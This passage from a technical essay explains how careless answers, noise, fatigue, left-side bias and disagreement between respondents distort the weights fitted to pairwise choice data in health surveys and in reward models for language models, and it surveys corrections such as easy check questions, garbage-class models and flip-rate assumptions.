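| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 4.56 | 2.19 |

Lapses, in which people answer as if by coin toss, make them seem more evenly balanced between the features than they are. If the true weights are 4 and 1 and 20% of answers are coin tosses, the fitted weights are 2.05 and 0.78, so their ratio falls from 4 to 2.6. If 2% are coin tosses, which is roughly the highest rate consistent with Boerstler and colleagues' results on clear pairs, weights of 2 and 1 hardly change.

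The same percentages can arise in other ways. One person in five might answer every comparison by tossing a coin while the others never do, or one in ten might reverse every answer. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model of unreliable workers, Crowd-BT, in which a worker reverses the expected answer with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, Crowd-BT predicts exactly the percentages in the example.

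Lapses can also change the ratio in the other direction if the survey asks different questions. Suppose the researcher adds pairs in which one patient leads by both a decade and a child, and pairs in which one leads by a decade and the other by a child. If all four kinds of question are equally common and the person answers 20% of them by coin toss, the best-fitting weights are 1.36 and 0.64. A decade then seems to be worth 2.1 children, compared with 1.8 in the survey with only one-feature questions, so the same careless person seems to care relatively more about life gained.

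This happens because no weights can match all four percentages. Odds multiply in a logit model, so odds of 4.1 for the decade and 2.2 for the child imply odds of 9.0 for a patient who has both advantages. Because of the lapses, the person's actual odds of choosing that patient are only 6.2.

### How much of the disagreement is error

The best recent human data on this come from political science, where researchers call these surveys conjoint experiments. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published studies and added new surveys, with 9,472 respondents in total. People who answered the same question twice, moments apart, chose the same option only about 75% of the time.

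Like Birnbaum, Clayton and colleagues assume that people have definite preferences but sometimes report the wrong one, which they call swapping error. If everyone does so equally often, 75% agreement implies that about 15% of answers are swapped. The observed share choosing an option is then:

observed share = swap rate + (1 − 2 × swap rate) × true share

With 15% of answers swapped, a feature that truly raises support for a candidate by 10 percentage points would seem to raise it by only 7.

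The projoint software guide *Correct Measurement-Error Bias* says that ignoring such errors underestimates preferences and falsely suggests indifference. Clayton and colleagues say, more cautiously, that removing the bias often strengthens a result but sometimes weakens it or reverses its sign. A difference between two groups can reverse if one group makes more errors than the other. Suppose 80% of one group and 70% of another truly prefer candidate A, but the first group swaps 25% of its answers and the second swaps 5%. The observed shares are 65% and 68%, so A seems more popular in the second group.

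Assuming that each person has a definite preference, as the swapping model does, changes how her inconsistent choices are interpreted. In the kidney example, a person with a weight of 1 per child picks the patient with the extra child 73.1% of the time. The logit model treats the other 26.9% of her choices as a sign that her preference is moderate. The swapping model treats them as mistakes, and if a researcher removed them, she would seem to choose that patient every time. Both interpretations can be useful. The swapping model estimates how many people prefer each option, whereas the logit weights also depend on how strongly they prefer it.

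### A feature that drops out halfway

Suppose the person stops looking at the number of children halfway through the survey. In the first half she picks the patient with the extra child 73.1% of the time, and in the second half 50% of the time. The average is 61.6%, which gives a weight of 0.47. Her weight on a decade stays at 2, so a decade seems to be worth 4.2 children.

The fitted weight of 0.47 is not her true weight in either half of the survey. It is slightly below the average of those two weights (1 and 0) because the software averages her choices rather than her weights. If she also became less noisy about life gained after simplifying her rule, so that her weight on a decade rose from 2 to 4, the fitted weights would be 2.6 for a decade and 0.47 for a child, and a decade would seem to be worth 5.5 children.

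Ordinary fatigue distorts the ratio much less. If the person keeps weighing both features but the noise in her answers doubles in the second half, the fitted weights are 1.42 and 0.74, and a decade is worth 1.9 children. This is consistent with Hess and colleagues' travel surveys, where allowing for changes in noise barely affected willingness to pay. A researcher who knows only that people answered less carefully later on therefore can't tell how much this distorted the weights.

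The fitted weights don't show whether a person ignored a feature in some comparisons, because someone who always gave a decade a weight of 2 and a child a weight of 0.47 would produce the same percentages over the whole survey.

### A pull toward the left-hand option

Suppose the person favors whichever patient appears on the left, as if that position added 0.5 to the patient's value. If she otherwise valued two patients equally, she would choose the one on the left 62.2% of the time.

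If the survey always shows the better patient on the left, the pull adds to both weights, which become 2.5 and 1.5, and a decade seems to be worth 1.7 children. If the better patient is always on the right, the weights become 1.5 and 0.5, and a decade seems to be worth three children, even though the person's preferences and habit are the same.

Randomizing the sides doesn't remove the person's habit of favoring the left, but it makes most of the effect resemble noise, because the pull helps the better patient half the time and hurts that patient the other half. The person picks the patient with the extra decade 92.4% of the time when that patient is on the left and 81.8% of the time when that patient is on the right, which averages 87.1%. The fitted weight on a decade is 1.91 and the weight on a child is 0.94, so a decade is still worth almost exactly two children.

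A habit that only tips close decisions does less harm than one that replaces the decision altogether. In Factor-BT, another model that Shejole and colleagues describe, a person answers some questions according to the options' value and others according to irrelevant features, such as their position on the screen. Suppose she clicks left in 20% of her answers, whatever the options are. If the options are placed on random sides, these clicks have the same effect as coin tosses, so the weights are 1.42 and 0.78.

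According to Clayton and colleagues, most researchers hold the left-right order fixed and ignore its effect. Ignoring it distorts the learned weights only a little if people weakly favor one side and the better option is equally likely to appear on either side. The distortion can be larger in a survey that always puts the same kind of option first, such as the status quo.

### Pooling people who disagree

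Reward models and health valuations usually combine many people's answers, which gives consistent people more influence than inconsistent ones. Suppose Carla cares only about life gained and David cares equally strongly, but only about children. They answer the same number of questions, but David's answers are four times as noisy, so Carla's learned weight on life gained is 4 and David's learned weight on children is 1.

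Carla picks the patient with the extra decade 98.2% of the time and David does so half the time, for an average of 74.1%. Carla picks the patient with the extra child half the time and David does so 73.1% of the time, for an average of 61.6%. The pooled weights are 1.05 for a decade and 0.47 for a child, so Carla's preference counts more than twice as much as David's. If their answers had been equally noisy, the two weights would have been the same.

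This may be reasonable if David is noisy because he doesn't care much about the outcome. It is harder to defend if he is tired, or if he finds the choice difficult because he thinks about it more carefully. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer would be like Carla and would pull the pooled weights strongly toward length. Even if Carla never made a mistake, though, the pooled weight on a decade would rise only to ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

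Shejole and colleagues model differences in reliability with a separate scale, β, for each worker. It is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for one who answers at random and −1 for one who reverses their preferences. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model omits β, so it treats every worker as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that earlier researchers let this noise setting vary with the annotator's expertise and the type of feedback.

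But Carla and David differ in more than reliability. In Shejole and colleagues' model, every worker has the same underlying values, or the reverse of them, so the model can't describe two people who care about different features.

It may also be impossible to tell from pairwise answers that such groups exist. One person with weights of 1.05 and 0.47 would produce the same percentages as Carla and David together. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theoretical result by Qin and others that if annotators differ and give only pairwise preferences, finite data can't identify how preferences are distributed among them. To identify it, researchers need people to rank at least three responses.

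### How many answers it takes

The calculations so far assume unlimited data. If the person in the main example answers only ten questions about the extra decade, she has a 28% chance of choosing it every time, which would make the fitted weight infinite. Choosing it nine times gives a weight of 2.2 and choosing it eight times gives 1.4, so her true weight of 2 isn't a possible result.

With 100 answers to each kind of question, the standard errors are about 0.31 for the weight on a decade and 0.23 for the weight on a child. The 95% interval for their ratio is about 1.2 to 3.4 children per decade. To estimate each weight to within 0.2, a researcher needs about 900 answers about decades and 500 about children. Whereas lapses shrink weights, small samples exaggerate them slightly, so the average estimate from 100 answers about an extra decade is about 2.04.

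Most surveys ask each person far fewer questions than this and get their precision by pooling many people's answers. Even in Keswani and colleagues' unusually long kidney survey, each session's model learned from only 60 answers.

Sampling error shrinks as people answer more questions, but the distortions remain. If 20% of answers are lapses, chosen as if by coin toss, the error in the weight on a decade (0.58) exceeds its standard error after about 20 answers. If people modestly favor the left-hand option and sides are assigned at random, this takes more than 1,000 answers. Lapses can therefore matter in a small survey, but a modest preference for the left matters mainly in large data sets such as those used to train reward models.

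*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a theoretical analysis. When the learner's model of the situations in which people gave their preferences is inaccurate, part of the error in the learned reward comes from that inaccuracy and part from the limited sample.

The number of answers needed also depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. If one patient is ahead by 1, a majority of 11 answers will favor that patient about 95% of the time. If the patient is ahead by only 0.1, reaching 95% takes about 1,100 answers. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the amount of data a model needs depends on two factors, the size of such margins and how well the comparisons connect the options. Suppose some annotators compare answers A and B while others compare C and D. Without shared features or comparisons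 that link the two pairs, the researcher can't tell whether A is better than C, however many annotators respond.

### When the wrong state comes out on top

Distorted weights don't always change the decision. Doubling the noise halves every score but leaves the same patient ahead, so it doesn't affect anyone who uses only the ranking. The change can still matter when someone combines the scores with another quantity. For example, if an AI system has a fixed penalty for long answers, halving the scores makes the penalty count twice as much relative to them.

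For rankings, what matters is how many children a decade seems to be worth.

| Source of inconsistency | Weight on a decade | Weight on a child | Children per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Twice the noise | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 20% coin tosses | 1.42 | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| Children ignored in second half | 2 | 0.47 | 4.2 |
| Left-hand pull, better patient always left | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
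| Left-hand pull, random sides | 1.91 | 0.94 | 2.0 |

A ranking changes if the trade-off between two patients falls between the true ratio and the fitted one. With the coin tosses, this happens only when the patients are nearly tied. For example, if patient A would gain 10.5 more years and patient B has two more children, A is ahead by 2.1 to 2.0 under the person's true weights but slightly behind under the fitted ones, so choosing B would be a small mistake.

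Ignoring children in the second half has worse consequences. If A leads by a decade of life and B by four children, B has the higher true score, 4 to 2, but A has the higher fitted score, 2 to 1.9. Choosing A would be as bad, by the person's own standards, as losing a decade of life.

Lapses can also make the fitted weights rank two patients in the wrong order when someone cares much more about one feature than the other. If her true weights are 4 for a decade and 1 for each child, a decade is worth more to her than three children. But if she answers 20% of the questions by coin toss, the fitted scores are 2.05 for the decade and 2.33 for three children. In a direct comparison of those two patients, with the same rate of coin tosses, she would still choose the one with the extra decade 68% of the time. The error arises because the researcher inferred her preference from questions about one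 feature at a time.

Reward models are particularly prone to this kind of error because people can't compare every answer a language model might write. If the reward model gives too much weight to one feature, tuning will favor answers that have a lot of it, including answers unlike any the annotators saw.

### Learning from behavior with the wrong model

AI researchers have studied the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from a series of actions, such as moves in a game. They usually assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that people take better actions more often, according to a logit formula. They have used theorems, simulations and a little human data to study what happens when this assumption is wrong.

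*Human irrationality* (2021), a simulation study, compared inferring a person's goals using a correct model of their irrationality with inferring them using a model that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. Irrational behavior sometimes made the goals easier to infer, but only with the correct model. Using the wrong model hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one simulated maze, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a larger one farther away. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the nearby reward was not much smaller than the distant one.

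Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality but gets the noise level wrong still correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving. No other error is guaranteed to leave that ranking intact. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result. In the kidney example, doubling the noise only makes the assumed noise level wrong, so it doesn't change the ranking.

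They also prove, more encouragingly, that the learner will identify the best behavior as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other, even if the rest of the model is wrong. The person with weights of 4 and 1 meets this condition despite her lapses, yet the fitted weights favored the wrong patient. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the learner sees how people act in every situation. A survey covers only some comparisons and uses the weights to predict the rest.

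The first theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a tiny difference between their assumed and actual behavior can produce an enormous error in the learned reward. But the proof changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions the learner observed, and Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

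Their second theorem gives a limit on the error if behavior satisfies a condition called strong log-concavity:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between actual and assumed behavior

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler measure from earlier, and c measures how sharply the probability of each action responds to a change in the reward. If the condition holds, improving the model of human behavior lowers the limit on the error proportionally.

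The condition fails for a pairwise survey with two weights because it requires every answer to carry information about every weight, and a question about an extra decade gives no information about the value of a child. A version of the condition that averages over all the questions might still work, and Hong and colleagues expect weaker conditions to be enough.

They also ran simulations in which people misjudged risks, were short-sighted or were still learning the task. Small errors in the behavioral model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's position using models that resembled this program to varying degrees. The error was smaller when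 the model was more similar to the program.

These experiments support Hong and colleagues' optimism only for simple goals. In each one, the learner had to find a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it couldn't make the mistake that matters most in the kidney example, which is shrinking one weight more than another.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to measuring error by the squared distance between weights, as Hong and colleagues do. That distance is 5 between weights of 2 and 1 and weights of 4 and 2, although both pairs rank patients in the same order. It is only 0.0005 between weights of 0.01 and 0.005 and weights of −0.01 and −0.005, although these pairs rank patients in opposite orders.

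Skalse and Abate therefore measure how differently two rewards rank the possible ways of behaving. They prove that if small changes in the reward always lead to small changes in behavior, as in the Boltzmann model, a small error in the observed behavior can cause a large error in the ranking. With the tiny weights above, for example, the person chooses the extra decade 50.25% or 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the ranking.

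This is a worst case, so we can infer little from it about how often such reversals happen. Someone who picks the extra decade 88.1% of the time is far from the point where her weight would change sign. Some of Skalse and Abate's other results concern errors about how people discount the future or what their actions will lead to. Those errors don't arise in a survey that simply describes two patients.

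Later researchers have tended to emphasize the pessimistic results. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Hong et al. and Skalse and Abate as evidence that inferring rewards can be highly brittle when the behavioral model is wrong. That is accurate for the worst case, but it leaves out Hong et al.'s second theorem and experiments.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a method that trains a language model on people's pairwise choices without a separate reward model. It considers the case in which no set of scores can reproduce the log-odds of those choices. Occasional random answers are enough to cause this. If someone's true scores for answers A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, and she answers 20% of questions at random, her log-odds are 1.42 for A over B and 0.78 for B over C. Scores that matched both would put A ahead of C by 2.19, but her actual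 log-odds for that pair are 1.83. No model that gives each answer a single score can match all three log-odds, however large the model is.

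## What survey design and modelling can correct

Researchers can correct some of these distortions if they can measure the error behind them. They have to prevent others when designing the survey, because the answers alone won't contain the information needed to correct them.

### Measuring careless answers with easy questions

To measure lapses, a researcher can repeat a comparison in which one patient has a large advantage, such as three more decades of life and one more child. Someone with weights of 2 per decade and 1 per child who always paid attention would pick the wrong patient only about once in 1,100 answers, so nearly all her wrong answers are lapses. If she tosses a coin for 20% of the questions, she gets half of those wrong, or 10% of all her answers. Her switch rate is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

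The researcher can then correct the answers to the other questions. If λ is the share of coin tosses:

true share = (observed share − λ/2) / (1 − λ)

When 20% of this person's answers are coin tosses, they pick the patient with the extra decade 80.5% of the time and the patient with the extra child 68.5% of the time. The formula corrects these figures to 88.1% and 73.1%, which recover the original weights of 2 and 1.

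The easy question has to be very easy. If the better patient leads by only one decade and one child, ordinary noise raises the share of wrong answers to 13.8%, and the researcher will estimate that 28% of answers are coin tosses instead of 20%. But someone skimming may still notice a huge difference, so very easy questions can miss lapses that affect harder ones.

The switch rate also depends on how lapses are spread across people. If one person in five tosses a coin for every question and the others never do, 10% of the answers to the easy question will still be wrong, but the switch rate will be 10% instead of 18%. The share of wrong answers is therefore a better measure of the overall lapse rate, while the switch rate shows whether a few people account for most of the lapses.

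A wrong estimate of the lapse rate distorts the ratio between the weights as well as their sizes. The table shows the result when the true rate is 20%.

| Coin tosses the researcher assumes | Weight on a decade | Weight on a child | Children per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.42 | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.65 | 0.87 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.67 | 1.18 | 2.3 |

Estimating the lapse rate to within five percentage points takes about 550 answers to easy questions, so in practice a researcher can estimate it for a group but not for one person. Correcting for lapses also magnifies sampling error. With 100 answers about an extra decade, the standard error of the corrected weight is 0.47, compared with 0.31 for someone who never lapses. Reducing the error to 0.31 would take more than twice as many answers.

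In Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study, answers to the clear pairs implied that at most 2% of all answers were random. Correcting for them would raise a fitted weight of 1.93 only to 2. The share of random answers was probably higher in the sessions that the researchers had removed for failed attention checks.

### Why majority votes exaggerate the weights

A researcher who has asked each question three times might keep only the person's majority answer, hoping to remove the noise. If the person picks the better patient with probability p each time, her majority answer favors that patient with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This raises 88.1% to 96.1% and 73.1% to 82.2%, so the fitted weights become 3.20 and 1.53 instead of 2 and 1. A decade still seems worth about two children, but the person seems much more consistent than she is. Fitting the model to all three answers would give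 2 and 1.

She gives the same answer all three times in 69% of the comparisons about a decade, but in only 41% of those about a child. Keeping only her majority answer also discards this difference, which is evidence about the weights.

Taking a majority vote inflates the weights by roughly as much as lapses shrink them when 20% of answers are coin tosses. The vote then gives weights of 2.20 and 1.18, which are closer to the truth than the 1.42 and 0.78 from the raw answers. At a different lapse rate, the two errors would not cancel as well. A majority vote makes sense if the researcher only wants to know which of two patients the person favors.

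### Whether to exclude people who fail a check

Many researchers deal with careless answers by excluding the people who seem careless. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 choice experiments from 2015. Of these, 28 included a question with a dominated option, and in 46% of those, researchers excluded people partly or wholly for choosing it.

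Tervonen and colleagues object to excluding people who choose the dominated option. These people may have more trouble with numbers or health information, so excluding them can bias the results, and it makes the sample less representative of the population. Random utility theory also predicts that some attentive people will choose the dominated option by mistake.

Researchers used each study's fitted weights to predict how many people would fail each question. Of the 14 questions they could analyze, seven had significantly fewer failures than predicted, five had about as many, and two had more. They suggest that this comparison can indicate whether a survey was well designed.

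But the comparison can easily miss carelessness, because careless answers shrink the fitted weights and so raise the predicted number of failures. If people with weights of 2 and 1 answer 20% of the questions by coin toss, the fitted weights predict that 10% will choose a patient who is behind by a decade and a child. The actual figure is 13.8%, and with 100 respondents the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. Disagreement between people also shrinks the pooled weights and raises the predicted number of failures, although nobody disagrees about a dominated option.

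Jonker, Roudijk and Maas tested how well repeated and dominated questions detect careless respondents in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (2022). Sensitivity is the share of careless people a check catches, and specificity is the share of attentive people who pass it. When people choose between two options at random, a single check of either kind has a sensitivity of only 50%, and a second dominated question raises it to 75%. Repeated questions usually have lower specificity than dominated ones.

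Jonker and colleagues added both checks to four new surveys and concluded that the checks are unreliable. In all but one scenario, they did considerably worse than root likelihood, which a researcher can calculate from the ordinary answers. Root likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a fitted model gives to the person's actual choices. In a survey with equal numbers of questions about a decade and a child, someone with weights of 2 and 1 would typically score about 0.62. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 0.38 under the same weights.

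Root likelihood also needs no check questions, which leaves room for more questions about the weights. But the researchers used a fitted choice model to decide who was careless, which may have favored a score that also comes from such a model. Researchers who rely on the score can also mistake unusual preferences for carelessness. A sincere respondent who thinks patients with children should wait longer will score badly if the researcher calculates the score from everyone else's weights.

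In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) asked respondents who had failed checks on their answers to explain why. Of 201 respondents, 34 failed at least one check, and 38% to 42% of those 34 gave reasons other than ignoring information or using a shortcut. That is only about 14 people, and some may have invented their reasons afterwards, but it still shows that a failed check can have an innocent explanation.

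Someone who always chooses by one feature is especially hard to classify, because she might care a great deal about that feature or might not have read the others. MacDonald and colleagues fitted a model that sorts people into groups, including groups in which a single feature decides the answer. A person had an even chance of belonging to such a group if she followed one feature in 8 to 10 choices, depending on the feature, so a single cutoff for everyone would misclassify some people. In the group without a dominant feature, two of the weights differed significantly from those for the whole sample, so including people who chose by one feature may have biased the results.

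None of these studies supports excluding someone for one failed check. In many surveys, excluding people seems to make little difference. Ten of the studies in Tervonen and colleagues' review compared the results with and without the people who had failed, and none found that the model was sensitive to the exclusion. A researcher can publish the weights with and without these people, so that readers can see whether excluding them matters.

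### A separate class for random answers

A model can also reduce a person's influence without removing her. *Fitting garbage class mixed logit models in Stata* (Jonker, 2024) describes software that estimates the probability that each person is answering at random. It can let everyone else's weights vary from person to person around an average. Jonker tried it on 750 people from a commercial survey panel, who each made 13 choices between tests related to antibiotic use. The tests differed in speed, convenience and how much confidence people could have in the result.

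| Model | People answering at random | Speed | Convenience | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random class | – | 1.23 | 1.84 | 3.62 |
| Random class, 50% expected in advance | 34% | 3.06 | 5.05 | 10.52 |
| Random class, 20% expected in advance | 28% | 2.49 | 3.90 | 7.80 |

Modelling the random answers separately made the average weights two to three times as large, but changed the ratios between them much less. The weight on confidence was 2.9 times the weight on speed in the model without a random class, and 3.4 or 3.1 times in the models with one. Someone who needed only the ratios would have lost little by leaving out the random class.

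Adding the random class also changed the estimates of how people's preferences differ. Without it, people who cared more about one feature seemed to care more about all of them. A mixture of attentive and random respondents would create this pattern even if no attentive person had such preferences. Once the model included the random class, people who cared more about speed cared less about convenience, which Jonker finds more plausible.

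The results depend on how many random responders the researcher expects. Jonker considers 50% too high, since 10% to 25% is common in commercial panels. This assumption affects predictions less than it affects the weights. With a weight of 7.80, the average person would choose the less reliable of two otherwise identical tests about once in 2,400 choices, and with a weight of 10.52 about once in 37,000, rates that are hard to tell apart with thirteen choices per person.

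Jonker introduced the method in *The Garbage Class Mixed Logit Model* and showed, by reanalysing four surveys, that it can have the same effect as screening people out by hand. It suits surveys in which a few people answer everything at random. If everyone lapses occasionally, there is no separate group of careless people to identify, and the correction from easy questions is more appropriate.

### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

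An adaptive survey uses a person's earlier answers to choose her next question. Comparisons between options she values almost equally reveal the most about how she trades one feature against another, but she also answers them least consistently.

Suppose a researcher suspects that someone values a decade as much as two children, and asks her 200 times to choose between a patient with an extra decade and one with two extra children. If the guess is right, her switch rate is 50%. Her answers still narrow the ratio to between about 1.7 and 2.3 children per decade, provided the researcher knows roughly how noisy they are. The same number of questions about one feature at a time gives a range of about 1.2 to 3.4. The near tie is more informative because a slightly different ratio would noticeably change how her answers split. However, the researcher can learn only the ratio between her weights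 this way, not their size.

Random answers do little harm in an adaptive survey. They favor each patient equally often, so they don't change which pairs are tied, and if 20% of answers are random, the researcher needs about 56% more answers for the same precision. A pull toward the left-hand option is more harmful because it shifts close comparisons most. A pull of 0.5 in log-odds moves a tie from 50% to 62%, but an 88% preference only to 92%. The survey therefore needs to vary which patient appears on the left.

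Some methods choose questions that are harder than necessary. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn what a person wants by asking her to compare movements. A popular method picks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses about her weights. They prove that this method gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical options, even though the answer reveals nothing. In their example, a robot unsure how fast to reach for a plate asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second.

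They instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty if her weights were known

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible. If the options are identical, both sets predict a 50% chance of each answer, and the expected information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one set predicts that the person will choose A 90% of the time and the other predicts 10%, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The person finds this second question easy, even though the researcher can't predict the answer. In Bıyık and colleagues' user study, people reported that such questions were easier.

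This resolves the conflict early in a survey, when very different weights are still plausible. Later, the weights that remain plausible predict the same answer to every question except those close to a tie. The researcher can then scale up both options. If a decade is really worth 2.2 children, a person with a weight of 1 per child will choose one decade over two children 55% of the time, and three decades over six children 65% of the time. This works only if the weighted sum still holds for such large differences and the noise doesn't grow. Jonker et al. warn in *Health Economics* that statistically efficient questions are typically more complex, which makes people answer less consistently and encourages shortcuts.

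Adaptive surveys can also lose their advantage over random questions if people change their minds. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared two adaptive methods with random questions on simulated people with different kinds of inconsistency. When noise affected only the final choice, so that close comparisons produced the most mistakes, the better adaptive method still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise. When the simulated person drew slightly different weights for every question, both adaptive methods did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level.

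They also simulated people who changed their weights once. With five features, the better adaptive method was usually outperforming random questions again within 10 to 20 questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, it often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because it had chosen its questions using answers that no longer applied. The simulations stopped at 50 questions, so adaptive methods might recover in a longer survey. Drift therefore seems to be a bigger problem for adaptive surveys than near ties, and a few random questions near the end would help to detect it.

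Comparing 15 options in every possible pair takes 105 judgments, but someone who wants only the best option can ask fewer questions. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) proposes choosing each comparison based on the current ranking. It also proves that, under its model of noise, the most informative single question about two options is to compare them directly. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) first uses quick ratings to find the good options, then pairwise comparisons of the close contenders.

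### Letting people say that they can't decide

Offering a "cannot decide" option spares people from guessing, but the researcher then has to interpret that answer. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups 15 choices between kidney patients. The 60 people in the first group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the second could also say they would flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers.

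| Group and method of counting | Answers for the more popular patient | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83.4% | 1.62 |
| Could flip a coin, coin flips left out | 88.7% | 2.06 |
| Could flip a coin, half a vote to each patient | 77.3% | 1.22 |

The two ways of counting the coin flips give log-odds that differ by a factor of 1.7, and neither reproduces the forced choices. About 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the more popular patient to match the first group. If the two groups had similar views and the coin option didn't affect the other answers, many people who wanted to flip a coin were leaning toward one patient.

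Forced choices can also be consistent for reasons that people wouldn't endorse. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to pick one overwhelmingly picked the patient who drank less, but when flipping a coin was an option, most people preferred it. A researcher who saw only the forced choices would conclude that one drink a week matters a great deal.

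In a second survey, they tested several explanations for indecision. According to the simplest, people flip a coin when the patients are close in value:

P(flip a coin) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^D + e^(−D))

Here D is the difference in value and λ is now the person's willingness to flip a coin. If λ is 1, she flips 58% of the time when the patients are tied and 27% of the time when one patient's value is higher by 2. This model fitted best for 29 of the 106 people. A model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving fitted best for 22, and the ordinary logit model for only five. These rankings are rough because each person's model was fitted to 20 answers, but they suggest that people avoid choosing for different reasons.

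Researchers disagree about whether to keep ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with comparisons of two AI models, leaves them out, arguing that they can only reduce the information per judgment about which model people prefer. That is reasonable if the goal is only to find out which model is ahead. But a tie can be very informative when the goal is to learn weights. Someone who can't choose between one decade and two children may be revealing her exact trade-off, or she may just be unwilling to decide who gets the kidney. Asking which patient she leans toward would help to distinguish these cases.

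### Asking how strong a preference is

People can also say whether they prefer an option slightly or strongly. *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* reviewed 22 tools that help patients choose treatments and found that 17 ask for answers on a scale, such as "strongly prefer left" to "strongly prefer right". The stated strength seems to be informative, because in a small study, people judging AI answers repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones.

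Asking whether a preference is slight or strong can add considerable information when the comparison is clear. If a person says "strongly" whenever the difference she perceives, including noise, exceeds 2, her answer contains about 2.6 times as much information about the weights as a plain choice when one patient leads by 2 before noise, but only about 1.2 times as much when the patients are tied. These figures assume that the researcher knows where the person draws the line between slight and strong. People draw it in different places, and someone who becomes more willing to say "strongly" as the survey goes on can seem to have changed her weights.

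### Adding noise levels and position to the model

Giving each person a separate noise level stops consistent people from dominating the pooled weights, but only if people agree about the trade-off. Carla and David from the previous section disagree, because she cares only about life gained and he cares only about children. If the model allows them different noise levels but one shared ratio between the features, the best fit gives children no weight and treats David as someone who answers at random. The model also needs to let the weights vary between people, which requires more answers from each person.

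Correcting for a habit of favoring the left is easier. The researcher adds a constant c to the log-odds of choosing patient A when A is on the left and subtracts it when A is on the right. In the earlier example, the person picked the patient with the extra decade 92.4% of the time on the left and 81.8% on the right. The log-odds are 2.5 and 1.5, so the weight is their average, 2, and c is half their difference, 0.5. The survey has to vary the positions and record them. If the better patient is always on the left in these one-feature questions, no calculation can separate the habit from the preference.

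The constant works less well if the person sometimes clicks left without reading. If she does this in 20% of her answers, adding the constant raises the fitted weights only from 1.42 and 0.78 to 1.56 and 0.82, because these clicks are lapses as well as a habit of choosing left.

### Training reward models on flipped labels

Most developers have only one answer to each comparison, so they can't see directly which labels are wrong. They can instead train a reward model on the assumption that a fixed share of labels, ε, are wrong, as in the swapping model from the previous section. The careless person tosses a coin for 20% of the labels, which flips half of those, or 10% of the total. Training on that person's choices with ε set to 10% therefore recovers the weights of 2 and 1.

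Label smoothing also allows for wrong labels, but it adds to the shrinkage instead of undoing it. It trains the model towards, for example, 90% confidence in each label instead of 100%, which limits overconfidence in comparisons that appear only once in the data. With the same careless answers, the fitted weights fall further, from 1.42 and 0.78 to 1.07 and 0.61.

Assuming too high a flip rate also distorts the weights. If someone never lapses but the developer assumes that 10% of her labels are flipped, weights of 2 and 1 become 3.7 and 1.3, and a decade seems to be worth 2.8 children instead of 2. The logit model already expects people to make unusual choices when the options are close, so the total amount of disagreement is a poor guide to the flip rate, ε, and easy comparisons with a known answer are a better one.

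Recent methods allow the error rate to vary. Shejole and colleagues' model uses reliability scores, so even a worker who reverses every preference provides useful information. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* adjusts the noise level instead of holding it constant, which makes sense if annotators are more reliable on some questions than on others. But if a model identifies unreliable workers by their disagreement with the majority, it can discount the answers of a minority who consistently want something else. Repeating some comparisons with the same worker would help prevent this.

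### Replacing people with language models

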